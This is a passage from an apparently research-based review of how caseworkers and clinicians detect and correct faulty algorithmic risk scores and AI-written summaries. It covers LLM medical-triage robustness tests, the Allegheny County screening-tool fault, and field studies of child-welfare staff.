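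Evidence on whether the extra text improves predictions is mixed. Zhang and Coston summarise an experiment by Mallari and colleagues in which language models generally predicted reoffending less well than conventional models and people did. They also summarise one by Lee and colleagues, in which training a language model on summaries of outreach workers' notes improved its predictions of housing placements. Zhang and Coston don't name the language models used in either experiment, and both results may be out of date.

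Notes can also be a poor guide to a case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that language tools could bring out useful context from child welfare notes, but that tracking a family's progress was hard, partly because caseworkers had moved on to new and more urgent problems and the goals in the written plan were out of date. A model that relied on the plan could penalize a family for failing to meet goals that its caseworker had sensibly dropped.

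*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, tested whether irrelevant wording changes medical decisions. Five language models judged more than 6,000 versions of medical cases, and ten doctors judged about 2,450 of them. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the description in a more emotional or more hesitant tone. For each version, the model or doctor decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. The majority view of three doctors on the original version counted as correct.

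GPT-4o's answers matched that view 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the individual doctors' answers did (90.5%). When the description became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest initial accuracy, never lost more than four points. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did.

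GPT-4o did the rewriting, which may have changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Changed medical facts are less likely to explain these drops. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but it held steady partly because the researchers had selected cases where the doctors' majority decision didn't change.

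All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. A changed answer is also not always an absurd error, because a visit and a day's wait may both be defensible in a borderline case. But no competent doctor would defend the mistake a model makes when it advises a patient who clearly needs to be seen to stay at home because the description is chattier.

### Invented facts in social work notes

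Language models also write some of the records used in later assessments. British social workers increasingly use AI tools to transcribe and summarise their conversations with families. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, studied these tools with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The study found an AI-written summary that recorded suicidal thoughts the person had never expressed (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*). This kind of study cannot measure how often such errors occur.

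The social worker who was in the room could spot the invented statement immediately if they read the summary carefully while they still remembered the conversation, but a colleague who opened the file a year later could not. Recalculating a risk score from the file would not reveal the error either, because the false statement would now be in the source record.

The original recording could settle the matter, but Hilborne reports that Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some of these tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. A parent who disputes a statement in a care case may then be unable to prove that they never said it. Lefley adds that people could also falsely deny accurate notes once the audio has gone.

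Summaries can affect decisions even when they contain no invented facts. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a test with altered medical cases, summaries written by a language model changed clinicians' treatment decisions but not those of the language models. Since then, the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children in the UK, has begun attaching AI summaries to the referrals its caseworkers read, which number about 1,200 a month. It has published no figure for the summaries' accuracy, according to Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026). The service could measure accuracy by having staff compare a random sample of summaries with the original referrals.

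## A scoring fault in Allegheny County as a natural experiment

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some evidence of how workers act on a wrong risk score, something tests on invented records cannot show. For about two and a half years, the software at the county's child protection hotline showed staff wrong scores as they decided whether to investigate real families.

### The tool as launched in 2016

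The county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes how workers use it. A worker takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and enters the details, and only then sees a risk score. The worker can screen the report in, screen it out, or ask for a preliminary check on whether an investigation is warranted. The process takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including writing a report for a supervisor. Workers must screen in allegations of abuse, so the score matters mainly for reports of neglect and other concerns short of abuse.

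The developers used nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014 to build the tool's two models, one predicting placement away from home within two years and the other predicting new referrals. The worker saw only the family's highest score. If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, but the worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

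An invented family with three children shows how the parts fit together. The last two columns give the scores the software might have produced if it had wrongly counted the family's earlier referrals as zero.

| Child | Placement score | New-referral score | Placement score with fault | New-referral score with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old | 11 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| 6-year-old | 18 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
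| 1-year-old | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |

With correct inputs, the worker sees an assessed score of 18 and the mandatory label, both because of the 6-year-old's placement score. With the fault, the worker sees a shown score of 13 and no label.

The label depended only on placement scores. If the 6-year-old's placement score had been 17 and the 15-year-old's new-referral score had been 19, the worker would have seen a higher number, 19, but could have screened the report out without asking anyone.

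### What went wrong

The software's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with five earlier referrals could get the score of a family with none. Workers could see the correct history in the records system, but according to Cheng and Chouldechova they did not know that the software was using different data. The county fixed the fault in February 2019, 30 months after the launch. But in an April 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it as a problem in the tool's first year.

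A 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues covered 10,946 referrals made between August 2016 and December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most errors were small, with about 10% of cases off by more than five points.

The fault had a much larger effect on the mandatory label. The label should have appeared on 2,849 referrals but was missing from 1,958 (69%). Of the 932 referrals that showed the label, only 41 should not have had it.

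Few of the displayed scores would have looked absurd, since a 13 is believable for a family that should have had an 18. A separate fault was much easier to see, because for the first four months newborns' scores appeared as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. The county fixed that fault by the end of November 2016. Neither research team reports how anyone discovered either fault, so it is unclear whether the zeros got attention sooner because they were impossible.

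### The 2020 study

The scoring fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare decisions about real families when the score shown to workers was right, too low or too high. They left out referrals without a score and those where workers had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse. That left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records for individual children.

The researchers first checked whether workers paid attention to the tool. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as its staff could handle, but the mix of families investigated changed. Among referrals whose assessed scores qualified them for the mandatory label, the screen-in rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

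However, workers relied on more than the shown score. They screened in 66% of the referrals that displayed the mandatory label, but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The gap was wider for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Even when a child's shown placement score was more than 12 points below the assessed one, a referral that should have displayed the label was about as likely to be investigated as one that did display it.

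The investigations that followed seemed to support these decisions. In the 11 to 15 group, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Across all investigations, the share of families accepted for services rose from 18% before the launch to 21% afterwards, the share connected to an already open case rose from 19% to 23%, and the share not accepted fell from 63% to 56%. Investigators never saw the score, so a misleadingly low one could not have directly influenced their decisions.

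De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers could often identify wrong scores and override them appropriately. The county agrees and takes the results as a sign that its staff use the tool without relying on it too much.

### Correcting a score without noticing the error

The same results could appear even if no worker noticed a wrong score. Suppose workers never look at the score but read the family's history in the records system, and investigate 60% of families with a long history and 30% of the rest. Now take 1,000 referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15. In 400 of them, the software has missed a long history, so the assessed score is higher than the shown score. The other 600 families have short histories and correct scores. Workers investigate 240 of the 400 and 180 of the 600, which gives the 60% and 30% that the researchers found.

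The gap in services may have the same explanation. A family with a long history is more likely to need help, whatever score the hotline worker saw.

Running the faulty software on calls from 2015, before the county had a tool, could separate the two explanations. If workers had also investigated 60% of one group and 30% of the other that year, the gap would have come from the families' histories rather than from a reaction to a wrong score. Nobody can run this test because neither the county nor the researchers have managed to reproduce the fault.

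Workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they did not ignore it altogether. In the 2022 reanalysis, the screen-in rate for referrals that deserved the mandatory label rose from 65% to 77%, while the rate for all other referrals fell from 61% to 49%. (These figures are higher than those in the 2020 study, so rates are safer to compare within each paper than between them.) The rise is surprising because more than two thirds of the deserved labels were missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the scores shown for most of these families were still fairly high. They also suggest that having a tool based on past records may have made workers pay more attention to family histories in general, in which case the tool improved some decisions even when its score was wrong.

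The study gives strong evidence that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, which protected many families from the fault. But it does not show that any worker saw a score of 13 and thought it must be wrong. The workers did not know about the fault, which suggests that anyone who did suspect an error did not pursue the suspicion.

The assessed score is also an imperfect measure of what workers should have done, because it forecasts placement or another referral without using what the caller said. Suppose a family has an assessed score of 19 and a shown score of 14, and the worker screens the report out because the children moved in with their aunt last week. The study would count that as a failure to catch an underestimate, even though the worker may have been right. The researchers used services as a second measure, which helps with this problem, but only for families whom workers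 screened in, because nobody visited the others to find out whether they needed help.

### What the 2022 reanalysis changed

The 2020 study mostly compared simple percentages. For the reanalysis, the same researchers used a logistic regression that controlled for the assessed score, the month, the type of allegation and which worker took the call. This let them compare referrals that were shown correct scores with similar referrals that were shown wrong ones.

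Among similar families with the same assessed score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low, such as an 11 instead of a 16. The odds would have been equal if workers had seen through the fault perfectly, and a lower score should not in itself make an investigation more likely. The probable reason for the difference is that the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero, so the fault mainly affected families with something on record. Those families seem to have been at higher risk than their assessed scores indicated, since after an investigation their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high.

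This makes it harder to measure how well workers corrected the scores, because the families with wrong scores were a different kind of family from those with correct ones. It can also mislead anyone who studies the workers' decisions without knowing about the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, when the displayed score was the same, workers screened in referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. When they accounted for the fault, the gap almost disappeared.

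Workers screened in referrals that deserved the label at about the same rate whether or not it appeared, but the missing labels still mattered. If that rate was 77%, workers screened out about 450 of the 1,958 referrals with missing labels without the supervisor's approval that county policy required. Some of those decisions were surely sensible, and supervisors might have approved many of them. But the approval requirement existed to catch the bad decisions, and the fault removed that check without any warning.

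### Scores that were too high

The evidence that workers resisted wrong labels is much weaker than it appears. They still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled referrals, and the drop from 66% may be due to chance. If the 57% is based on about 41 referrals, the number in the reanalysis, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 72%, which includes 66%.

Comparing the 57% with the 66% for all labelled referrals shows whether workers treated wrong labels differently from right ones. Finding out whether the wrong labels misled them requires comparing the 57% with how often they would have investigated the same families without the labels. The reanalysis suggests that a wrong label, together with the inflated score, made the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times as high as for similar referrals with correct scores. That would raise a family's chance of an investigation from 36% to 57%,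 for example. Workers could therefore have been more sceptical of wrong labels than of right ones and still have investigated many families because of them.

These investigations also seemed less useful. The odds that one led to services or a reopened case were about 70% lower than for similar referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as a hint of commission errors, because the effect on screening had a p-value of 0.02 and they required 0.01 for statistical significance. They had only 41 cases, too few to provide much stronger evidence.

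Workers also overrode many correct labels. If the rates from the 2020 study applied to the 932 labelled referrals in the reanalysis, workers and their supervisors screened out about 320 referrals, about 18 of which had wrong labels. Overriding the other 300 or so was not necessarily a mistake, because a high long-term risk does not mean that the current call needs an investigation.

Cheng and Chouldechova found a similar imbalance in a larger sample of 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Among referrals shown with the same score, workers screened in underestimated ones 27 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to 16 points, and also adjusting for details such as the children's ages and the allegations reduced it to 12. With all of these adjustments, the screen-in rate for overestimated referrals was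 less than four points below the rate for correctly scored ones.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to detect, or that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about a needless investigation. Both explanations are plausible. A worker who finds five earlier referrals has a clear reason to distrust a low score. When the score is too high, the worker has to notice that nothing in the file justifies it, without knowing what the software counted. And if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a worker who doubts a high score may reasonably send an investigator anyway.

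Some apparent overestimates may have been correct during the call. The researchers calculated the assessed scores later, and if the person listed as the perpetrator had changed by then, the original score could look too high even though the worker had no error to catch.

People sometimes correct high numbers more than low ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistakes in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Which errors people correct may depend partly on which mistakes they most fear making.

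### Whether experience helped

Many of the hotline's staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might explain why they did so well. If so, newer workers may do less well, because they all start with a score on the screen.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 workers into three groups. The 11 senior workers had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior workers had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary. The groups faced similar mixes of scores and similar error rates.

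For referrals without the mandatory label, the adjusted increase in screen-ins for underestimated scores was 14 percentage points for senior workers, 15 for junior workers and 14 for temporary ones. New workers seem to have handled the fault as well as those who had done the job without a score. This fits the idea that workers were reading the families' histories, which all three groups could do.

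Junior workers followed the shown score a little more closely. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in their chance of screening a referral in, compared with 0.8 for senior workers. Across the scale from 1 to 20, that adds up to about 21 percentage points for junior workers and 15 for senior workers. Senior workers also screened in more referrals at every score, though supervisors said they sometimes gave experienced staff more complex cases.

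The study provides little evidence on whether experience helps workers deal with wrong labels. Among labelled referrals with inflated scores, the screen-in rate was about five percentage points lower when a senior worker had handled the referral, but the differences between the three groups of workers were well within chance. If the gap is real, senior workers may have made a better case to their supervisors. The study measured experience only by when workers started and how many referrals they handled, so a "junior" worker might have spent ten years in child protection elsewhere.

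### Conditions that may have helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer informed guesses about why the workers succeeded, based partly on conversations with county staff. They put most weight on access to information. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the software's copy was not. Workers also had time to check those records. A worker who saw only the score, or who had five minutes per call, would have been much less likely to avoid the error.

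Workers in Allegheny County were used to looking for the information that was missing. Dutch probation officers had no comparable advantage, because rereading a client's file would not have revealed that OxRec was using the wrong formula.

Another possible factor is that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. If the screen had shown "earlier referrals: 0" beside the number, a worker who had just read about five of them might have reported the fault in the first week. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that a neat summary might also have persuaded workers not to open the original records, causing them to miss more children at risk. An agency could try to get both benefits by showing the software's inputs only after the worker has read the records and written down a provisional decision. However, according to the 2022 reanalysis, the evidence on asking people to decide before they see a recommendation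 is mixed.

Workers could also override the score on their own for most referrals, and overriding even the mandatory label required only a supervisor's approval. If the county had screened families automatically, nobody could have stepped in for those with falsely low scores. That is a good argument against full automation, but an agency would still need a way to find the fault, since the hotline had people making the screening decisions for the entire 30 months.

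### The tool since the fault

The county still used the tool in October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page, which says the score estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. The county's 2024 review says more precisely that the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home. A child can come to harm without a removal order, so the web page's description makes the score sound more complete than it is.

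Later versions dropped the model that predicted new referrals. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that a high score from that model could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Dropping it removes one source of misleading scores, since a feuding neighbour's repeated reports could produce a high score.

The tool remains controversial. WESA (2023) reported in January that several people had filed civil rights complaints about it, while Rittenhouse (2026) finds that it reduced racial disparities in screening and removals.

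The change that matters most for a future fault is how the software presents its results. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 produces a "high-risk protocol" message instead of a number, and the default is to screen in. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the worker sees a "low-risk protocol" message and the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do.

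The messages probably influence decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that screen-ins rose substantially for children the tool classified as high risk after the county introduced a later version. Other policies changed at the same time, so the message may not explain the whole increase.

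Suppose the old fault returned and lowered the score of a family with children aged 8 and 11 from 18 to 12. In 2017 the worker would have seen a score of 12 and made the decision without any default. Under the 2024 rules, the same error would replace a high-risk message with a low-risk one and change the default from investigating the family to closing the report. A worker who had read the family's history could still object, but would now need a supervisor to override the default. The results from 2016 to 2018 may therefore overstate how well staff would handle the same fault today.

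## Observation of caseworkers using scores

The records from Allegheny County show what hotline workers decided, but not what they thought of the scores. Recordings of caseworkers discussing scores provide some evidence of this. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and the county filmed some of these meetings for researchers. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports.

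### Guessing the score in Douglas County

Each team went through the family's history and the new report, then talked until it reached a provisional decision. Each report took about 12 minutes on average. As part of a randomised trial, some teams then opened a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The score came from a lasso regression with 460 predictors, taken from child welfare and public benefits records. It used nothing from the new report. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

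Workers sometimes tried to guess the score first. In one meeting, one person guessed 8 and another guessed 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the worker who had guessed 8 decided to "stick with 8". Guessing first is a quick way to look for absurd errors, because a large gap between the guess and the actual score is a reason to check the file for a mistake. The teams usually came up with an explanation for the gap instead.

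One report concerned a child injured in a fight with their mother. The team wanted to investigate regardless of the score. One worker thought the score "would be a 1" without the family's criminal history, because the model did not take the injury into account. The worker was right about the injury. Two families with identical histories would get the same score even if one child had a broken arm and the other had missed a dental appointment. But the worker seems to have been mistaken about the criminal history, since the model did not use parents' criminal records.

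The county's training described the score as a forecast from the family's history alone. A score of 1 for an injured child could be reasonable as such a forecast, though it would be absurd as a measure of present danger.

In another case, a team screened out a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. In two separate discussions, workers also agreed that a child's death in the family should produce a high score. One said that if it didn't, there was a problem with the tool. This is the same idea as a direction test. The worry was realistic, because a lasso tends to drop rare items and few families have lost a child.

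### Doubts about unwelcome scores

Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that it agreed with. When workers had decided to screen a report out and the score was low, they remarked that this "makes sense" and moved on. If a failed database search had turned a 17 into a 4 when a team was already leaning towards closing a report because the caller had given few details, the wrong score would have reassured the team. Such an error could leave a child in danger, and the team would have had no reason to look for it.

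Caseworkers paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which would have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

When a score conflicted with their decision, workers gave three kinds of explanation. Some cited facts that could be checked. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, and left out the new step-parent with whom the child was temporarily living. If the team was right, the score was based partly on the wrong adult. Other workers guessed at how the formula worked, suggesting for example that it gave too much weight to alcohol. In four more cases, workers justified screening out by noting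 that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. Those are sensible reasons not to open another investigation, but they don't show that the score was wrong.

The teams had little information when they guessed about the formula. Everyone had received three hours of training, but it did not cover the technical details, and some workers admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

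The transcripts are good evidence of how workers reasoned, but we cannot tell from them who was right. In a case of suspected neglect, a team screened out a child with a score of 19. A worker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school that day. Another experienced worker might have found those details alarming. The score did not prove the team wrong either, since about two thirds of children with even a score of 20 would stay at home. Judging the decision would require finding out what happened to the boy, and even that would not be conclusive.

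### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one worker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have been scratches, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with screening it out, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Both changes were towards investigation, and in both cases workers reconsidered facts they already had after seeing the score.

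A regression of decisions on scores found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04), but this does not rule out a strong one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. Over the 19 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, the odds of an investigation could fall to a sixth or triple.

Eiermann and colleagues take the lack of a strong association between scores and decisions as confirmation that scores rarely led workers to reconsider. The two changed decisions are better evidence for that, because a team that never changed its mind could still show a strong association if its own views tended to match the scores. The lack of a strong association suggests instead that the teams and the model ranked families differently, perhaps because the teams relied on the new report and the model on the past. *Better Together?*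 (2025), a field experiment in child protection, adds that screening can be informed and the tool useful even when decisions do not vary with the scores.

The workers also knew that researchers would study the recordings, and the tool was new to them. The county has since updated it.

### What Allegheny's call screeners noticed

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, where workers had used a risk assessment tool for about five years. The researchers mention critics' fears that such tools could introduce "absurd errors" that humans would not otherwise make. The workers gave them several possible examples.

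In the clearest case, a score seemed high mainly because the data wrongly included a child's father. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the workers screened the report in because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit. The deciding fact in each case was available during the screening, and any competent worker would have used it.

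Other complaints were more debatable. A supervisor objected to high scores for 15- and 16-year-olds whose only reported problem was truancy. But the tool predicts removal over two years, and a teenager with a long history in the system may have a high chance of being removed. The score could be accurate and still be of little help with a call about missed school. Workers also discounted high scores when they believed separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. They may often have been right, but a parent in a custody dispute can be telling the truth.

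Old criminal records caused similar disagreement. One screener dismissed a parent's record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a related study in which a worker said that somebody's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This view is reasonable for one parent who has stayed out of trouble since, but too sweeping as a rule.

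In the oddest example, a supervisor ran the tool several times on what looked like the same information and saw the score change, once from 14 to 7. A database may have updated between runs. Noticing the change required no knowledge of the family, and a programmer could have investigated it without settling any argument about risk. Kawakami and colleagues report that such experiences led some workers to see the tool as unreliable and to distrust it in general.

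### Home-made tests and wrong beliefs

Call screeners in Allegheny also guessed scores. Some would run the tool without one family member, then add that person and run it again. By changing one fact, as a developer might to test the tool, they learned something about how much a relative's record could matter. One screener described a mother with no history at the agency. When staff added the father, who had children with other people well known to the agency, the report became an automatic screen-in.

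Workers were often roughly right about what affected the score. They believed that repeated referrals and younger children raised it, which matches the model's weights. They also believed that listing more people on a report raised it. That was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight. A supervisor blamed public assistance records, which the county had removed from the model in 2018. Another worker told the researchers that the current allegation had no effect, then watched a score rise after adding allegations of neglect and substance abuse.

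A worker with wrong beliefs about the inputs can reject a correct score or accept a wrong one. Someone who thinks that the number of children inflates the score may dismiss a correct 19 for a family of six. The same worker may accept a 19 that comes from a stranger's record, because the size of the family seems to explain it.

The county had deliberately told staff little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. One participant still admitted entering fewer allegation types when they seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. The secrecy also left workers less able to recognise a fault.

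### Reporting a suspected fault

When workers in Allegheny overrode a mandatory screen-in, they had to explain why in a text box, which they could also use to report suspected errors to the people who maintained the tool. Several told Kawakami and colleagues that they had largely given up on sending feedback. Some had received no acknowledgement, and others had received replies defending the score. One said, "we are told why we're wrong." These are the workers' accounts, and the maintainers may have been right about many of the disputed scores. But workers who expect such replies are less likely to report strange scores, including any caused by a real fault.

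Suspicion of the scores had been common for years. In a process evaluation that Allegheny County (2019) published, 72% of call screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate. The scoring fault lasted until February 2019, so many of them had probably seen wrong scores. But they could equally have meant that they sometimes disagreed with a score, and a programmer would not have known from their answers to look for failed database queries.

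Some workers also felt pressure not to disagree with the scores. An analytics team discussed the number of overridden mandatory screen-ins at monthly meetings. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but workers believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One participant described helping screeners through high-scoring reports with no safety concerns, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers sometimes followed such scores against their own judgement, and investigators then complained to supervisors about the needless visits.

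People were not always aware of this influence. One call screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same person switched from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the mandatory level. Interviews alone would have missed this, which is a reason to be cautious about other workers' claims that they ignored the tool. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* also discusses differences between the perceived and actual effects of these models.

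The tool had supporters too. All four supervisors and some screeners used it when they were unsure. One screener found it helpful for reports of dirty homes, where personal or cultural values might distort their judgement.

### A checklist for sex trafficking

Some tools leave staff less room to disagree. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months of fieldwork at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, including observation of 55 meetings and interviews with 20 staff. State rules required the agency to screen foster children over ten for signs of sex trafficking. Staff had to refer a child to a specialist team if they found three "at-risk" signs, or a single "high-risk" or "confirmed" one.

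The signs included unexplained money, clothes or electronics, travel out of the area, and unwillingness to talk about an older partner. If all three count as "at-risk" signs, a 16-year-old with a new phone, a weekend away and an 18-year-old boyfriend she won't discuss would meet the threshold. A case manager described a teenager whose results led colleagues to ask about her long-term boyfriend, "Is that her boyfriend or her pimp?" The case manager knew her well and saw no need for a referral, which would have given her a new case manager and ended a relationship that had taken time to build.

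Of the 20 people interviewed, 15 said the checklist missed important context, but 13 said it had alerted them to signs they had not considered. A supervisor on the specialist team complained of an influx of unnecessary referrals. Trafficking is easy to miss, however, and a trusted case manager can be wrong about a boyfriend. Saxena and colleagues did not establish which of the children in the disputed referrals were being trafficked, so the complaints are not evidence of how many referrals were unnecessary.

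### Corrections hidden in the inputs

Staff who cannot override a result may change the answers that produce it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes this with the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a 104-item questionnaire that covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. The state uses it to choose a level of foster care and set foster parents' pay, so it measures need more than risk.

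One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. A questionnaire completed in October would have shown the child doing fairly well, but everyone involved knew the depression would return, so staff raised the scores in advance. A therapist also pointed out that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy and begin to face what happened to them, so a worsening score can accompany successful treatment.

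Staff also raised scores for less defensible reasons. A supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next, and that case managers felt pressure to produce a score that supported that amount. In the data, an adjustment for a predictable depression looks the same as one made to satisfy a foster parent. Nobody could count these corrections or tell how many were justified, and any model trained on the scores would use both as if they were facts about the child.

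### When forms and case notes disagree

An error can also enter the record before any software calculates a score. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci et al., 2022) used data on 2,000 cases in Washington State to compare a standard risk form with caseworkers' notes on the same families. The form recorded no risk on the relevant item in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 25% of cases where they described medical evidence of sexual abuse. Conversely, it recorded a moderate or higher risk in 45% of cases where the notes indicated that the child could protect themselves.

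Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure the form's accuracy, since the same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes. They give the example of a worker who records sexual abuse on the form but writes in the notes that a parent is now protecting the child. That would explain a form with a higher rating than the notes, but not a form that records no abuse when the notes describe medical evidence of it. In some of those cases, the evidence may have emerged after the worker filled in the form.

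A model that used the forms could give a low score to a child whose notes describe a dangerous home. The score would be absurd because the danger was recorded in the file, but it would result from an entry that a person made on the form. Workers also used the form to rate how well parents cooperated with the agency, and poor ratings were associated with higher overall risk, so a caseworker's dislike of a mother could affect her score.

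Caseworkers' notes are not a reliable standard for checking the scores. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used records from 277 families to predict which children would not return to their parents. The most accurate model based on form scores identified 16.7% of these cases, and the most accurate model based on the notes identified 35.7%. A coin toss would have identified half, though with many more false alarms. The percentages equal one in six and five in fourteen, so they may rest on a handful of test cases. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and Guha, 2023) found that notes record how risk changes during a case, which a fixed score misses, but it also warns of biases in the notes.

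### Bound by a checklist in New Mexico

Ivy Woodward, a former child protection supervisor in New Mexico, told Coda Story about a girl in foster care with her grandfather. The girl's mother had said that he raped her when she was young. Woodward asked for an investigation, but a caseworker from another office used the state's safety checklist, Structured Decision Making, and reported no cause for concern. The agency left the girl where she was. Months later it emerged that her grandfather had been abusing her all along.

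The checklist uses no machine learning. Workers may tick a danger only if they have observed it or can otherwise prove it, so a credible warning from a relative might leave every box empty. Woodward felt that her training and experience had become "a moot point because the tool said so". In 2022 a consultancy reviewed five cases in which children had died. Other staff at the agency said that the checklist sometimes rated a child "safe" despite their significant concerns, and they believed they could not act against the result.

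The agency denies that workers must follow the checklist. Sarah Meadows, who heads its research and assessment bureau, said that workers who believe a child is unsafe should not walk away, "Safety tool be damned." Barbara Vigil, then the head of the agency, told legislators that investigators had wrongly treated the tool as the final word, and the agency promised better training. Workers can also raise the separate risk rating by one level with a supervisor's approval. But nearly a quarter of the agency's positions were vacant in spring 2023, and a worker rushing between emergencies may not have time to argue for an exception.

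Woodward is not a neutral witness, because she left in 2020 and sued the agency for retaliation over another case. The agency settled the lawsuit without admitting liability. Her account also conflicts with that of a former investigator from the same town, who said that colleagues made up their minds first and then clicked through the boxes. Agency staff described the same habit in focus groups. When investigators work that way, a wrong "safe" rating comes from their own judgement, and a better checklist would not prevent it.

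## Experiments and outcome data on human correction

Researchers running an experiment know which risk scores are wrong, whereas caseworkers in a meeting do not. However, many of the best-known experiments don't give participants any important fact that the tool lacks. These experiments test how far people follow believable errors rather than how well they catch absurd ones.

### Wrong scores without a deciding fact

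*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises two sets of experiments with people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial, or each applicant was to default. Some also saw the prediction of a model trained on past cases. Participants' pay depended on their own predictions, so they had a reason to give honest estimates.

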